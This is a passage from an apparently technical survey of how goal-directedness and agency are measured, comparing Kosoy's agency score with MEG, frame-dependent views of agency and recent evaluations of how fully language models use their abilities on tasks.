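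The ε-greedy model has the same symmetry only when there are two actions. It includes agents with ε = 1, which never take the best action and so always take the worse of the two. With four actions, the model spreads the probability ε over the three other actions, so ten best moves gain 16.5 bits over chance and ten worst moves gain only 0.7.

### Mice, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They test MEG and similar definitions on pathological cases:

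- A mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none.
- A stone craves cheese but can't move.
- A mouse collects black holes, and every move takes it into one.
- Two mice look for the same cheese, and each bases its decision on the other's.

In the first three cases no behavior serves the goal better than any other, so pursuing it looks the same as wandering at random. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that MEG is zero for the mouse without cheese, but object that zero is also the highest possible score there, so every behavior is equally goal-directed. Kosoy's agency score is also zero, and the net score is negative, which seems right for the stone. The black-hole mouse gets a positive score only if the observer chooses a goal that depends on its route, and Kosoy's length penalty counts against such goals.

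The mouse without cheese is a harder case, because it may want cheese. Kosoy's score can detect this if the prior ζ allows for cheese. Suppose the mouse can smell cheese on the left, on the right or not at all, and goes left or right in response. There are eight such policies, and two of them always go toward any cheese. Each of those two scores 2 bits, even if the mouse's actual grid has no cheese. To compute this score, the observer has to know how the mouse would respond to smells it never encounters. MEG doesn't use this information, because it covers only situations that arise.

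The two mice are a problem for both measures. MEG requires a causal diagram without loops, and Rajcic and Søgaard note that game-theoretic replacements for such diagrams grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Kosoy's formula still yields a number because it treats the second mouse as part of the environment. But the difficulty then moves into the prior ζ, which must describe an animal that reasons about the first mouse.

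Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Kosoy's agency score penalizes longer goal descriptions, so a condition that half of the equally good random policies already meet is rarely worth including, because it adds only one bit to the score before the penalty.

### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue it. For each condition, they argue, the verdict depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. Together these choices make up a frame of reference. Most of them have a counterpart in Kosoy's formula:

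| Choice in the frame | Counterpart in Kosoy's score |
|---|---|
| Where the system ends | the list of actions and observations |
| Which variables show the source of an action | ζ, which determines what follows from each action |
| What counts as pursuing a goal | U, and the penalty for its length |
| What counts as adapting | ξ, which determines what behavior is unremarkable |

The last match is the loosest. Abel and colleagues point out that whether a fixed rule from readings to actions is adaptive depends on whether a change in output is enough or the rule itself must change. The baseline ξ similarly separates ordinary from impressive performance.

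ADAM removes some of this freedom by searching over U and ζ, but the boundary between the agent and its environment remains a free choice. For example, a car that steers by tossing a coin has a random policy if the coin is part of the car, but a deterministic one if the coin is part of the surroundings, since the car then just follows what it observes.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. They suggest that one could choose among frames by how useful they are for prediction, as Dennett's view implies. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also starts from the idea that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent. Kosoy hopes that these interpretations converge for strongly agentic policies.

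Even after choosing a frame, an observer is limited in how well they can predict an agent's behavior. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derives bounds on what an observer can infer from its past behavior about its actions in new environments.

### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask whether a model uses the abilities it has. Their measure is

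GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average return, R₀ is the average return of a policy that acts uniformly at random, and R* is an estimate of what the model could achieve by using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means no better than random, and a negative score means worse than random.

They estimated R* from subtasks. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, measuring them with a tool that makes random errors. They first tested how accurately the model estimated the height of a single block, then simulated the towers that a builder with the same accuracy would choose.

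In March and April 2025 they tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but no model reached it on the tower task. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Adding "really go for it" to the instructions helped, but performance stayed well below R*.

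This measure (GD) uses only the average return of a random policy. A car that is capable of a perfect run and turns left at 550 of 1,000 junctions has a GD of 0.1, however long the trip. Kosoy's agency score for the car is 10.2 bits, and it would grow if the car kept turning left at the same rate on a longer trip. Unlike Kosoy's score, GD also separates effort from ability. A weak model that does its best can have a GD of 1 and a low agency score.

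Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. It succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door. However, it also picked up the key in 17% of runs where the key was useless, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. An observer inferring the model's goals would have to decide whether getting the key was one of them or the key was a distraction.

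Arghal and colleagues also trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations, with about 70% accuracy. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Comparing moves to the reconstructed grid is similar to Kosoy's ζ, which evaluates an agent relative to its own beliefs. Part of the 58% could be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves often bring an agent closer to its goal.

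By contrast, Rajcic and Søgaard could not read goals from the weights of much simpler networks. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the weights identified the task no better than chance. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) tests for internal goals more directly, by intervening on a model and checking whether the text it then generates agrees with a chosen sub-goal.

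The intentional stance explains behavior in terms of beliefs and goals. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests the belief half, using decisions that depend on an unknown yes-or-no fact. For the most capable models, a single hidden belief per case was enough to reconstruct the answers to 16 different prompts, with an AUC above 0.90 (guessing gives 0.5).

None of these tests measures what share of random policies would do as well as the model. Arghal and colleagues use random guessing only to judge a decoder that predicts the model's next moves. In their grids, though, that share would sometimes be easy to calculate. In a maze with a single route of 20 moves, a uniformly random policy makes every move correctly with probability 4⁻²⁰, so a perfect run would have an agency score of 40 bits.
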